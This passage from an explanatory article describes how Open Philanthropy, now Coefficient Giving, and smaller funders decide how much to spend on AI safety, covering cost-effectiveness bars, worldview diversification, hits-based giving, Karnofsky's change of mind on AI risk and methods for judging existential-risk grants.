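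The page's example is a $350,000 grant to a team developing a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that official bodies would validate the scanner, that regulators would use it, and that this would reduce the lead in paint. Multiplying their best guesses gave a 0.16% cut in the harm lead does worldwide, or about 23,000 years of healthy life saved. That is about 6,500 units per dollar, more than three times the bar.

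This is sequence thinking, and the same bar of $50 per year of life could in principle apply to AI. If extinction would take 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 32 million years of life in expectation. At $50 per year, that would justify spending up to $1.6 billion. Coefficient Giving writes that similar principles guide all its work, but it describes its models as tools and "not the full basis for making any particular grant".

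### Dividing money between worldviews

*Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Karnofsky, explained how the organisation then called Open Philanthropy chose between causes. It described a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as health programmes for the poor, farm animal welfare or the prevention of global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy put significant money behind every worldview it found highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that looked best.

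For example, he compared malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. Nets cost about $100 per year of human life. The campaigns spared over 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year at 1% of a human's would find the campaigns 100 times as good as nets, while someone who gives hens no weight would find them worthless, a disagreement that more data about hens would not settle.

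Karnofsky's first argument for splitting the money was that returns diminish. He guessed that, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause would achieve only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, the two plans compare as follows:

- Everything to the best worldview: 2 × 5 = **10**
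- An even split: 5 + 9 × 1 = **14**

An even split does less good than giving all the money to the best worldview once that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. If returns diminish at the same rate at every scale, the ideal plan gives 53% of the money to a worldview that is five times as good, and more than 99.99% to one that is 4,000 times as good. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate makes AI safety 4,000 times as good as malaria nets. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for splitting works only when the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value. He thought they did, because he distrusted the calculations that put them orders of magnitude apart, and he linked this distrust to cluster thinking.

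Another of his arguments doesn't need the values to be similar. He imagined people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will give some to each person's favourite cause. Under his guess about returns, the rich person's own cause would achieve half of what it could have, while the other causes would gain a great deal. Splitting the money also kept experienced staff in several fields, in case the organisation later changed its mind.

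Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which replaces the 2016 article, now puts the moral argument first. It describes four worldviews and argues that there may be no common scale on which to compare them. The organisation divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. A forum post, *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, suggests that someone who wants to maximise total good should estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and move money until the last dollar does equal good in each. Coefficient Giving says it does this with its 2,000-unit bar, but it has no precise formula for converting a worldview's credibility into a share of the budget.

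Dividing a budget among causes limits the influence of any one estimate on the whole budget, as Karnofsky's limit does for a single decision. Even a very large estimate can't direct all the money to one cause. But a cluster thinker might reject an AI grant because the evidence for malaria nets is better, whereas a funder that has set money aside for AI compares AI grants mostly with one another.

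### Hits-based giving

Within each cause, Open Philanthropy drops some of the checks a cluster thinker would use. In its 2016 essay on hits-based giving, it wrote that it would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It expected a few enormous hits to make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital. The essay's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists can take such risks more easily than governments or companies because they don't have to satisfy voters or make a profit.

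The essay rejects several common requirements, including strong evidence, expert agreement and a full written justification. Staff should ideally give every outcome a probability, but in practice they often consider the best and worst plausible cases. A cluster thinker counts thin evidence and expert doubt against a project, but under the hits-based policy these may be the reason nobody else has funded a good idea.

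Famous successes are a biased sample, because people forget most of the failures. Karnofsky answered that his examples came from a fairly small group of philanthropists. The comparison with venture capital is also weakened because investors find out which companies made money, while AI safety funders may never find out which grants helped.

The newer version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and they see this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work. The direction of this correction is consistent with Smith and Winkler's argument, but the page doesn't give its size.

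### What changed Karnofsky's mind about AI

Karnofsky went from criticising a leading AI safety charity to making the cause a priority, and he published his reasons at each stage. In a post published by GiveWell (2010), he accepted that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" but didn't think the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a strong opportunity for donors.

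He explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute wanted to develop a theory for giving a superhuman AI goals that match what people want. Karnofsky had three main objections:

1. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, he thought that switching on such an AI would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
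2. The institute assumed that AI would be an agent, which acts by itself. He expected it to be a tool like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the decision to the driver.
3. The theory mattered only if AI developed in a very specific way. He thought the chance that it would turn out to be irrelevant was over 90%.

He also had doubts about the institute, which had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too.

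Karnofsky had changed his mind by 2016, as he explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had once assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and began to suspect that most experts were just uninterested. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but it got a good deal of praise, and the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made himself. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that the counterarguments he had assumed experts knew of didn't exist.

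Progress in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. And when he studied the history of philanthropy, he found more successes than he expected among long-term projects with little feedback along the way.

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk because he became more confident that the danger was real and that people could usefully work on it. His reasons include no new calculation, and he had known Bostrom's argument about the size of the future for years, so the number of lives at stake can't explain the change. This fits his own rule that better evidence should move a donor more than a larger estimate.

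Learning that experts have no strong counterargument removes a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous or that safety research works. Karnofsky's social circle had also changed, and he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had close ties to people worried about AI. Karnofsky thought this had influenced him only slightly, but nobody else can check that.

Expected-value reasoning mattered more when he decided how much priority to give the cause. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years. He argued that the stakes were higher than in any American policy cause, by more than enough to offset the low probability. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's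 decision to fund AI work. He left the organisation in 2024 and later joined Anthropic.

### A billion dollars a year

The grants have since become very large. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion, so AI received about a third.

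In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in AI risk for roughly the next decade, and that returns would fall steeply above that amount. The 2026 figure is at least ten times as high. The field has grown, which may have created more good projects, and Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, argues that transformative AI may arrive soon. To meet the standard of $50 per year of healthy life, $1 billion would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.6 basis points. The organisation's published methods don't show whether its staff expect to achieve more or less than that.

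Money may no longer be the main constraint. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff write that they closed an open call for proposals to free up time for planning new projects and finding people to run them. A figure in dollars per basis point doesn't count people's time, so a grant that looks cheap may be a poor choice if it occupies a scarce specialist for months.

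Outsiders can't tell how much the estimates influence grant decisions. *AI safety funder bulletin* counted Coefficient Giving's public AI grants but had no figure for the total value of the nonpublic ones. Even the public explanations may not show what persuaded the decision makers. Under the process Karnofsky described in 2016, staff recommended grants in internal documents, and other staff wrote the public versions after the main decision. Grant investigators forecast each grant's chances of success and track the results. These forecasts would test their judgement better than an estimate in basis points.

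Smaller funders have less reason to build detailed models. The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants averaged about $43,000. If an evaluator costs $100,000 a year, a two-week analysis would cost nearly a tenth of such a grant. NunoSempere says the fund's managers spent around an hour on each grant, but gives no source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has used a more formal method. Several evaluators each judge the value of giving the next dollar to each applicant, and software combines their answers. The resulting numbers measure the evaluators' opinions of relative value, not the risk removed.

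### Ten ways to set a bar

In the paper on thresholds, NunoSempere compares ten methods that a funder could use to decide which existential risk projects are good enough:

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates of risk reduction | With effort | Maybe |
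| Comparisons of relative value | Yes | Maybe |
| Estimates of intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks or thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No |

A randomised trial of whether a project prevents AI catastrophe would need many copies of the world, some with the project and some without. Calculating Shapley values would need even more copies, because they divide credit among contributors by averaging what each one adds to every possible combination of the others. A funder could run a trial on a smaller outcome, such as whether lobbying gets a law passed, but there are usually too few similar projects for this to work. Training programmes may be an exception, because a funder could compare the later results of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly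 missed out.

Direct estimates of risk reduction allow simple comparisons between projects, but they depend on personal beliefs that may not convince anyone else. NunoSempere adds that an estimator who takes the method far enough may also stop trusting the results. Intermediate outputs, such as research papers, new insights, mentoring and contact with policymakers, are much easier to observe. Evaluators who use them hope that a project with twice the output does about twice the good. But someone still has to decide how many papers are worth one change in policy, and that requires the kind of personal judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

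Funders can avoid some of this work by using thresholds. They can turn down an organisation that does nothing, or that is strictly worse than another applicant, without estimating extinction risk. Thresholds are least useful for projects in the middle, which are the ones funders need the most help with.

NunoSempere rejects scoring rubrics because a project with twice the score may not be twice as valuable, and may even be worse if the rubric gives too little weight to what matters most. Copying other funders also causes problems. Two funders may each turn down a good project because they assume the other knows something bad about it. Or each may wait for the other to fund the project they both like best, so it can fund its own second choice. Expert intuition works if the experts have good judgement. NunoSempere recommends using it only in moderation but doesn't expect grantmakers to stop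 relying on it soon, because there are too few people and tools to produce the estimates that would replace it.
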